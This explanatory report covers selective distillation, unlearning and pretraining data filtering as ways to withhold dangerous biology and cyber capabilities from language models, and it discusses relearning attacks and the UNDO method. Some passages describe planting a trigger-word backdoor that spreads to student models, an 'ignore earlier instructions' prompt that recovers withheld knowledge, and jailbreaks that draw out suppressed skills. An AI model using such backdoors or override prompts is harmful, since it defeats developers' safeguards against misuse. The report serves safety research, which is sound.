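# Removing Chosen Capabilities When Distilling AI Models: Effects on Performance and on Withheld Skills

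## How distillation works, and the difference between hiding a skill and lacking it

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to give a small, cheap model much of the ability of a large one. In selective distillation, the developer arranges the training to pass on general ability but withhold chosen capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons or skill at breaking into software. It is hard to judge whether this has worked, because a model can fail every question on a subject while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still store the answers.

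Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They wanted the accuracy gained by averaging many models' predictions without the computation needed to run all the models for every user. On a speech recognition task, averaging ten models raised accuracy on short slices of audio from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student model trained on their averaged predictions reached 60.8%.

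Cost is still the main reason to distill a model. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Jeff Dean, now Google's chief AI scientist, explained that distillation makes Google's smaller Flash models capable while keeping them cheap and fast. He added that a company needs the big model first to get a good small one. Major AI companies routinely distill their own models, according to policy researcher Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

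### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

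Here P stands for the teacher's probabilities, Q for the student's, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens x. For the three tokens above,

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Training adds it up over every position in a large body of text and adjusts the student's weights to shrink the total.

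Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. This heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to any token the teacher makes likely, so the student tends to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights by the student's probabilities instead. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this penalises the student for writing tokens the teacher makes unlikely, but lets it leave out some of the teacher's possible outputs altogether.

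A student learns much of what it knows from the teacher's small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image model that will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot. The gap between those two probabilities reflects how the model groups things. They made such gaps more visible by raising the "temperature", a number T that divides the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. With T = 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

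All this requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The developer has that access, but storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, and Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes keeping only a limited number at each position. Outsiders who use a model through a paid interface usually see only the text it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the token the teacher wrote then gets a target probability of 1, every other token gets 0, and the divergence reduces to −ln Q(x), the ordinary loss for training on text. If the teacher wrote the first token in the example, the student's loss would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. *SODA* (2026) calls this method sequence-level distillation and describes it as the dominant approach when a proprietary teacher's probabilities are unavailable.

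Averaged over very many samples, the text-only loss differs from the forward KL only by a constant, so in principle both train the student toward the same result. But each token of text carries much less information, so the student needs more tokens. In practice, Toner points out, distillation today often just means prompting one model to write training data for another.

A developer can start the student from random weights, so that it learns everything during distillation, or train an existing model further. Using an existing model saves a great deal of computation, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study in which every run began from the same pretrained student. But an existing model may already have the skill the developer wants to withhold, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that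 imitating a teacher without that skill does not remove it from the existing weights.

A student can also learn things that its training examples don't show. Hinton and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits without giving it any 3s, yet it correctly identified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. It missed most of the others because training had set its baseline tendency to answer "3", a single number inside the model, much too low. When the researchers raised that number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the teacher assigned to other digits. For example, a 2 that the teacher rated as slightly likely to be a 3 gave the student some information about what threes look like. Recognising digits is very different from virology, but in this experiment the student acquired the skill without the examples, and changing one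 number removed much of its apparent ignorance.

### Refusing, suppressing and lacking

Three quite different models can look alike from outside. Asked for help with a dangerous virus, none of them gives a useful answer.

One model refuses because its developer trained it to turn such requests down. Lee and colleagues note that this training leaves the underlying capability intact. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the training, can still draw out the answer. A safeguard classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, also leaves the skill in the model.

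Another model tries to answer and fails because its developer has applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. Unlearning uses a forget set of examples that show the capability to remove and a retain set of examples that show what to keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. A popular alternative, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the network's internal activity on dangerous text toward a random direction and keeps its activity on harmless text where it was. Both methods start with weights that contain the skill and change them until the outputs go wrong. If the skill survives, it is a latent capability, and the unlearning has only suppressed it.

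The remaining model lacks the skill because nothing in its training taught it. Researchers build such a model for comparison by training from scratch on the original data without the unwanted material, and they call it an oracle model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, precisely define the difference between removing a fact and hiding it. If unlearning has removed a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the resulting weights would be the same, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A model that only suppresses the fact doesn't meet this standard,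 even if it does badly when tested on it.

### Quizzes, and what lies under them

Most measurement still begins with a multiple-choice test. The common choice for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote with specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous facts or is closely related to them. A public test of the facts themselves would help attackers. Some of the knowledge it does cover is dual-use, as valuable to a vaccine laboratory or a network defender as to an attacker.

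Every question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25% on average. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, it should score about k + (1 − k)/4. In an early version of the paper, Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called CUT (the published version uses RMU) to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Its score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. By that formula, the share it could answer without guessing fell from about 54% to about 6%.

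*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the test researchers commonly use to check whether removing one capability has damaged others. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. People without special training scored 34.5%, and experts would score an estimated 89.8%. Zephyr-7B's average score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% after unlearning, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply, and the loss included introductory material that nobody needed to remove.

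Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They do not claim that a high-scoring model could help, since it may be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. They also trained simple classifiers on the unlearned models' internal activity, and these did barely better than chance at picking out the right answers. An automated jailbreak search got answers from another model, Yi-34B, in under 50 steps before unlearning, but produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps afterward. Li and colleagues concluded that the method did more than mask the knowledge. Later work on retraining suggests that this conclusion was too generous, at least for methods of this kind.

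A relearning test trains the model briefly on the forget set and records how fast the skill comes back. Lee and colleagues run it at several learning rates and count the fastest recovery, since an attacker would also choose the rate that works best. The speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Deeb and Roger call the lack of one the main problem with the approach. An oracle model can provide that baseline. If it needs far more retraining than the unlearned model to reach the same level, the unlearned model must have kept some of the skill.

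To test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them, Deeb and Roger collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a language model (mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) unlearn them all. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and tested it on the other 157. The retraining could not teach the held-back answers, so any that returned must still have been in the weights. Whether the facts had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model showed after the same retraining. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so if the original scored 60%, a model that had lost every fact would still reach 42% of the original's accuracy. Even allowing for guessing, 88% is far above what full removal would produce. The researchers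 also warn that experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more effective than it is, since facts from pretraining, the long first phase on general text, seem harder to remove.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that a model's score before retraining can reveal little about how easily it relearns a subject. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and removed the documents with the most medical content from the training text. One model then went through RMU, while another had been given a little unlearning at regular intervals throughout pretraining. Both did similarly badly on medical questions, with losses on the correct answers 4.69 and 4.09 higher than those of a model trained on everything. But the RMU model needed 0.15 million tokens of medical research text to predict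 such text as well as the unfiltered model, while the other needed 2.09 million, about fourteen times as many.

### When others can retrain the model

The difference between hiding a skill and lacking it matters mainly because someone other than the developer might change the model's weights, or a prompt might bring out a suppressed skill. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model once it is released. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident. Closed models are safer but still at risk, since some companies let customers fine-tune them and a thief could copy the weights.

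*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the material out of the pretraining data produced models that resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. But anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can still teach a model what it lacks. The amount required varies enormously with the subject and with how the skill is measured. The 2.09 million tokens in the medical experiment were only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

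A developer that distils its own models can withhold a capability at three points. It can change the teacher, either by unlearning the skill before distillation or by using a teacher that never had it, so that the student has nothing to copy. It can control the student's training material by choosing which prompts the teacher answers and discarding outputs that touch the subject. This may not be enough, as the missing threes suggest, and OpenAI raises a similar worry that a student trained on harmless coding outputs may pick up skills that are also useful in an attack. Finally, the developer can leave jobs such as exploiting software flaws out of later task training, when models practise whole jobs and earn rewards for success. The student then gets no practice at hacking, though it may still know a good deal about it.

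## Unlearning the teacher first, then distilling into new weights

A developer can try to keep a skill from reaching the student by making the teacher stop showing it, then training a new model to imitate the teacher. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2025, mostly on small models they had trained themselves, so they knew exactly what text each one had seen. Their main finding is that imitating this teacher keeps the skill out only if the student starts from weights that never held it, or from weights so badly damaged that little of it remains.

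### Two students with the same outputs

The first experiment used an ideal teacher, an oracle model trained only on the abilities to be kept. In the language version, English represented those abilities and Korean represented the one to remove. The researchers trained a reference model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and an oracle of the same design on 1 billion tokens of English. For the arithmetic version, they used models of 300 million parameters. They trained the reference model on all four operations, as both equations and word problems, and the oracle on only addition and subtraction.

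For each oracle, they then trained two students to match its probabilities on text that included Korean in one version and multiplication and division in the other. One student started from the reference model's weights, so it already had the unwanted skill, and the other started from random weights. For both, the KL divergence fell almost to zero, so their outputs on this kind of text nearly matched the oracle's.

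To test relearning, the researchers then trained both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, at each of ten learning rates. At every rate, the student with the old weights regained the skill quickly, while the student that began from random weights relearned it slowly, at close to the oracle's pace.

A toy network with two weights shows how models with equal outputs can differ in this way. Let the output be y = u·v·x, where x is the input, v detects some feature and u passes the detection on. Suppose the student with old weights has v = 2 and u = 0, and the fresh student has v = 0.1 and u = 0. Both output 0 whatever the input. Now train each on a single example, with x = 1 and a target of 1, using the squared error ½(y − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for u is (y − 1)·v·x = −v, so u rises to 0.2 in the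 old network and to 0.01 in the fresh one. The outputs become

0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

After one step, the old network is 40% of the way to the target and the fresh one has hardly moved. The old network still had its detector and only needed to reconnect it. Imitating an oracle that outputs 0 would not have removed the detector either, because once the output is right, the gradient is zero and training leaves v unchanged.

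Real networks are much more complicated than this, but Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, gives a similar explanation in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay from late 2025. He argues that when someone retrains a suppressed model, the easiest path for training is to reconnect the intact machinery. He admits that he has no formal argument for this.

Three papers from 2026 also support this conclusion. *Lost but not erased* describes speech models that heard German for 8,400 training updates and then only French. They later relearned German faster than models that had never heard it, but lost this advantage when the researchers replaced their earliest layers. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, networks with two different training histories went through the same 50,000 further updates. Their accuracies ended at 98.5% and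 98.3%, but their internal representations were, by one measure, no closer than after 10,000 updates. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves that an unlearned classifier can match a retrained one on every output and still differ from it internally. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and the relearning experiments are better evidence that they occur in practice.

Output tests, however thorough, therefore cannot prove to someone checking a developer's claims that a capability has been removed. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends a relearning test with an oracle model as the baseline. The oracle-matching experiment supports this recommendation because one of its two students would have passed almost any output test while retaining most of what it needed to read Korean.

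### Suppressing the skill before copying the model

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, because making one requires sorting the whole pretraining corpus and training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues instead distilled from an ordinary unlearned model, a procedure they called Unlearn-and-Distill. They tried three unlearning methods, each of which trains the model to minimize a loss L.

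Gradient difference, or GradDiff, uses

L = −L_forget + L_retain.

Both terms are the ordinary loss for training on text, and the minus sign makes training push the first one up.

Maximising entropy, or MaxEnt, uses

L = L_uniform + L_retain.

Here L_uniform is a KL divergence that shrinks as the model's probabilities on forget text approach 1/V for each of the V possible tokens. This loss trains the model to favor no token, whereas GradDiff trains it to predict forget text incorrectly.

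RMU works on the network's internal activity instead of its outputs. Leaving out the constants that balance the two terms, its loss is

L = Σ ‖h(t) − c·r‖² + Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

The first sum runs over tokens t in the forget set, and the second over tokens in the retain set. Here h(t) is the activity at chosen layers, h₀(t) is that activity before unlearning, r is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activity along r.

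The three methods produced quite different teachers. Before unlearning, the language model's error was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. MaxEnt raised the Korean error to 12.4 and the English error only to 4.99. The model uses the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 2 models, which has about 256,000 tokens. Giving every token the same probability would produce an error of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45, so MaxEnt had reduced the model almost exactly to blind guessing on Korean. GradDiff has no such stopping point, and it raised the Korean error to about 35, which requires confident wrong answers, and the English error to 5.08. RMU did worse. Even at its gentlest setting, it raised the English error to 5.46 and the Korean error to only 7.27.

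The distillation step then starts a new model of the same design from random weights and trains it with forward KL on the original pretraining text, which doesn't need to be labeled and still includes the Korean. On Korean passages, the MaxEnt teacher gives nearly flat probabilities, and the student learns to do the same. On English, the student learns from the teacher's normal predictions. The student trains for as many steps as the original model did in pretraining.

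With all three methods, in both language and arithmetic, the distilled student relearned the forgotten skill considerably more slowly than its unlearned teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The relearning attack was strong enough that even the arithmetic oracle, which had never been trained on multiplication, reached about 50% accuracy.

RMU on arithmetic was the weak case. The reference model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction and 86.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt lowered these scores to 80% and 1.3%, while RMU did worse on both counts, with 62% and 6.8%. The RMU model's student resisted relearning better than the RMU model itself, but much less well than the students of the other teachers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the result can depend on how cleanly the teacher was suppressed. This is plausible because a teacher that still gets some products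 right is still teaching multiplication, and its probabilities may favor the right answer even where its top answer is wrong. Hinton's experiment with the missing threes showed how much a student can learn from such probabilities. In a smaller trial, the team made a model unlearn how to tell stories with trees in them and then distilled it, and the student was easy to retrain. Because that skill is so entangled with related ones, it is probably a better analogue for virology than Korean is.

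Unlearn-and-Distill needs very few labels. The researchers marked less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted. Filtering requires a decision about every document, but a developer could train a classifier on the same small sample to make those decisions, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a teacher's knowledge of domains missing from the student's own training data, which is another reason to change the teacher.

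It is less clear whether a teacher can pass on something its outputs never openly show. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on benchmark material, then distilled them using unrelated text, which in some runs was only number sequences that the teacher had written. One student, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, after imitating such sequences. Sequences from a teacher without the benchmark training lowered its score to 47.4%. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on the same test, but their teacher had not improved on it either.

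Mansurov and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the teacher refuse any request containing certain trigger words. Students trained on the teacher's text refused about 1% of triggered prompts on average. Students trained on its full probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%, although none had seen an example of the backdoor. This result matters for Unlearn-and-Distill, which also trains on full probabilities. But the students in the backdoor experiment were pretrained, and half were identical to the model that the teacher came from. In the *Bitter Lessons* essay, Lee cites earlier work in which hidden traits passed through unrelated data only when teacher and student shared a starting point, which a student with random weights does not. The backdoor result therefore limits the claim that distillation leaves hidden traits behind, but doesn't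 refute it for students with fresh weights.

### Resetting the weights partway

Starting from random weights throws away everything the original model learned, and the student has to learn nearly all of it again. Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper and proposed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It begins with an unlearned model, damages a copy of it, and repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged version. The damage follows the formula

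θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is a weight in the unlearned model, θ′ is its new value, N is a random number of the kind used to initialise a network, α says how far to move toward a fresh start, and β scales the noise. Take a weight of 0.8 with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.5:

θ′ = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35.

With α = 0, the weights don't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, the result is a completely random network, and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. When α is between 0 and 1, every weight keeps a fraction of its old value, so the old structure is weakened but not erased. The noise mattered much less than the shrinking, and the method can work without any noise (β = 0).

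After the damage, distillation continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone once through the pretraining data. To score the outcome, the researchers placed each model on a scale between the unlearned model and one retrained on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance after a relearning attack. If, say, an attack brought the unlearned model back to 80% on multiplication, the filtered one to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, the robustness would be (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5.

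Both robustness and compute rose with α. In the language test, the relation was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, the gain was small until α reached at least 0.55. UNDO achieved about half the robustness of full retraining with about 30% of its compute. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

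That last figure somewhat understates the compute required, because it counts only training steps, and in distillation the teacher also has to run at every step. A training step takes roughly three times as much compute as running the model, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third, which raises 60–80% to about 80–107%. A developer could avoid part of this by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them. The figure also excludes the compute already spent training the original model. For a developer who hasn't trained anything yet and knows what to leave out, filtering the data from the start takes less compute. UNDO is for a developer who already has a trained model and wants to remove a capability from it.

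Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods after no retraining, after 40 steps and after 500. Two of the other methods are designed to resist retraining. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds weights where small changes hardly alter the loss, and RepNoise scrambles the network's internal activity on forget text. Both worked well at first but lost much of their effect as the retraining attack continued. UNDO, with α = 0.6 and a MaxEnt teacher, was more robust at every attack strength in both language and arithmetic, and came close to matching the filtered model.

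The comparison also included UNDIAL, the most instructive rival because it too uses distillation. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on an adjusted version of its own outputs, mainly to avoid the instability caused by increasing the model's errors, as GradDiff does. But UNDIAL never damages the old weights, and it too fell short of UNDO. *DUET* (2026) distils the behaviour of a model that withholds knowledge only because a prompt tells it to. A request to ignore earlier instructions raised the prompted model's score on questions about Harry Potter from 4.5 to 37.6, almost back to the original 40, while the distilled model's score stayed low. Distillation can therefore protect against this kind of prompt without starting from new weights. Resisting retraining is harder, and there the evidence favours new or heavily damaged weights.

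### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Korean and multiplication are convenient test cases because they are easy to distinguish from the rest of what a model learns. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP measures.

The first step, unlearning, was difficult because the forget and retain texts supplied with WMDP differ in many ways unrelated to danger. A model can learn to tell them apart by those differences and still fail to forget what the actual test covers. The researchers had another model rewrite both sets as questions and answers, which removed most of the unwanted differences. They unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU, applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, so that each weight kept three quarters of its value, and repaired the model on 300 million tokens of web pages, Wikipedia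 and chat data. They then attacked it in seven ways. In some, the attacker also shrank the weights slightly and added noise before retraining, and RepNoise was especially weak against these attacks.

UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but it also reduced general ability, lowering MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. When the researchers weighed that loss against the added resistance, UNDO had no clear lead over the other methods, whereas it had led by a wide margin on the small models. Its trade-off was among the best available in biology and competitive in cybersecurity.

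The explanation that Lee and colleagues offer is too little repair. Google had trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and 300 million is 0.015% of that. The small models had needed about 35% of their pretraining text in the language test, and about 20% in arithmetic, to recover from damage at α = 0.6. When the researchers tried stronger damage on Gemma, it did not recover:

| α | MMLU after repair |
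|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The setting that worked well on Korean reduced Gemma's performance to chance, so the researchers had to use one too weak to remove much.

Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. If Gemma also needed 20–35% of its corpus, that would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, well over a thousand times what they used. It might need more, because a crude model is presumably easier to repair than a finished one. The small language model saw 20 tokens of text per parameter, against several hundred for Gemma, and it was still poor when training ended, with an error of 4.94 on English, equivalent to choosing among about 140 equally likely tokens. The researchers also lacked Google's pretraining data, so part of the shortfall may come from the kind of text they used.

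### Whether the damage is necessary

Lee later drew a stronger conclusion than the paper had, writing for himself and not for the group. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, he suspects that no method will remove a skill from a finished model both robustly and with little compute. He argues that a network learns whatever structure helps it predict text, and that many skills come to depend on the same structure, so removing one means rebuilding much of it. Damaging the network makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the developer still has to test the result with relearning attacks. Lee is more hopeful about distilling into fresh weights, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway, and about training models from the start so that skills can be removed later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) takes the second approach, confining unwanted knowledge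 to designated weights during pretraining.

The main challenge to this view comes from research that tries to disturb the model as little as possible. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, ran 50 unlearning attempts on Llama-3.1-8B and attacked each with the same fine-tuning. Knowledge removed before the model's error on harmless text rose by 0.1% did not return, but the attack could usually restore what was removed later. They argue that crude unlearning breaks general concepts shared by dangerous and harmless text, and that an attacker can repair these concepts with any related material. They also think that breaking a model and then repairing it, as UNDO does, takes far too much compute.

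The follow-up paper, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), examines where in the network the changes land. When a model reads dangerous biology, the strongest patterns in its internal activity represent things like "virus", "outbreak" or "the", which harmless text also needs. The specifics are in weaker patterns. Of the weight changes the researchers analysed, an attacker's retraining put 34% into the 50 strongest directions, and ordinary unlearning methods put 33–41% into the same ones, so the retraining undid the unlearning. The RepSelect method damps the strong directions before each update, and only about 6% of its changes fell there.

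Sondej and colleagues tested it on models of 8, 9 and 15.7 billion parameters. After retraining, the drop in the probability of unwanted answers, relative to the original model, was 4 to 40 times as large as with GradDiff, RMU, UNDIAL and two other methods. MMLU stayed within 1–2% of the original, and a run took 5 to 20 minutes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses a similar idea and reports absolute scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. RMU alone lowered the score to 28.7%, but retraining raised it back to 54.6%. The best combination of methods lowered it to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%, with MMLU almost unchanged.

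These results make it hard to maintain that low-compute methods always fail. They don't show that distillation is unnecessary, though, because the attacks were different. These two studies, like Deeb and Roger's, retrain the model on some facts and test it on others. Lee's attackers had 8 million tokens of Korean, enough to teach a fair amount to a model that knew none, and the test measured how much faster the treated model learned than such a model. A model could lose particular facts about viruses but keep the general grasp of virology that makes new facts easy to learn. It would do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second. RepSelect's comparison leaves out UNDO, and no one seems to have settled the matter by testing both methods on one large model under the same attack. There also seems to be no published replication of UNDO at a larger scale.

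*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested a new low-compute unlearning method along with older ones and found that none withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. It suggests that a company that keeps its weights private can reapply the stored unlearning update, with little computation, after a customer fine-tunes the model through the company's service. This doesn't help once the weights are public or stolen.

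How well Unlearn-and-Distill would work on a large commercial model depends first on how the developer already planned to train it. Google, for example, made Gemma-2-2B by distilling a larger model throughout pretraining. A company that does this could unlearn the teacher first at little extra computing cost, and it would have the data and the long training run that the Gemma experiment lacked. A company that only fine-tunes an existing small model on a teacher's answers gets none of the method's protection. UNDO falls between these two approaches, and at the settings that gave strong robustness it costs nearly as much as training a new model.

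For a large model, unlearning in the teacher is the harder problem. The small experiments worked best when unlearning was almost perfect, which was easiest to achieve for Korean because it shares little with English. Addition shares much more with multiplication, and even with the best method the teacher lost seven or eight points of accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep. Finding software flaws and fixing them overlap even more. The student inherits any errors in the unlearning, whether they are useful skills the teacher lost or unwanted skills it kept. A capable student may also be able to work out some of the withheld material from related science or from documents it can look up, which a model of 100 million parameters could not do.

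## Leaving a subject out of pretraining as the standard of comparison

Lee and colleagues judged their distilled students by how closely they matched an oracle model trained without the skill. Studies of filtering, or deleting unwanted material from the training text, provide the same standard of comparison for more realistic subjects. They train models directly on original text, such as web pages and scientific papers, rather than distilling them from a teacher. Their results show how much less a model knows about a subject left out of its training text, and how much performance it loses elsewhere.

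The standard is less strict for real subjects such as virology than it was for Korean, because no classifier finds every relevant passage. A model trained on filtered text still learns some virology, and a student that matches it may have learned some too.

### Leaving out documents

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, describing their size only as "medium". One model in each pair was trained on ordinary data, and the other on data from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The removed documents were replaced with an equal number of others.

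Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing earns:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Allowing for guesses, even the unfiltered model could answer only about 12% of the questions, and the filtered model about 8%.

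The filter caused no significant drop on MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions, or in predicting code and prose. Mathematics scores were too noisy to interpret, rising at some filter settings and falling at others. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining.

The researchers found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents is a poor guide to its value as a filter. Prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to spot dangerous documents worked best on synthetic examples, but scanning the whole corpus that way would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller classifier. When they added the large model as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

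*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, gives more detail on a similar experiment. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and used a language model to list 6,178 technical terms from papers on dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase that used more scientific and instructional text. On a test set that included web pages, the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A less strict version sent flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Even checking both phases this way added less than 1% to the training compute.

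The researchers also had to remove questions that could be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and three other models could each answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. On the 868 that remained, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, a 42% reduction by the formula above. In a second format, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. Test-taking skill may therefore explain some of the filtered model's remaining above-chance score in the multiple-choice format.

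Filtering hardly changed general ability. Averaged over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strictly filtered one 55.5%, and the one with the gentler final phase 57.9%. On MMLU alone, they scored 44.9%, 43.2% and 44.8%, respectively. These changes are small and go in both directions, so they are weak evidence that filtering either harms or helps general ability.

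Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* also examined another group's models, which were trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. Developers of models that learn from genetic and protein sequences already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

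### Leaving out words

When an otherwise harmless article contains a few sentences on the unwanted subject, a document filter must either drop the article and lose everything else in it, or keep it and let the model learn from those sentences. A model can pick up a skill from many such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

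Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, a related subject, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The filter can then remove a few words from a story about hydroponic vegetables that mentions salmonella and keep the rest.

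Rathi and Radford tried two ways of treating a flagged token. Loss masking leaves the token in the model's input but drops its −ln Q(x) from the total loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also drops this term, but replaces the token in the input with a blank marker, which leaves gaps in the surrounding text. To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, they removed between 3% and 50% of the text, using models with 521 million parameters. When both methods worsened performance on medicine equally, filtering tokens did less damage to the prediction of biology papers.

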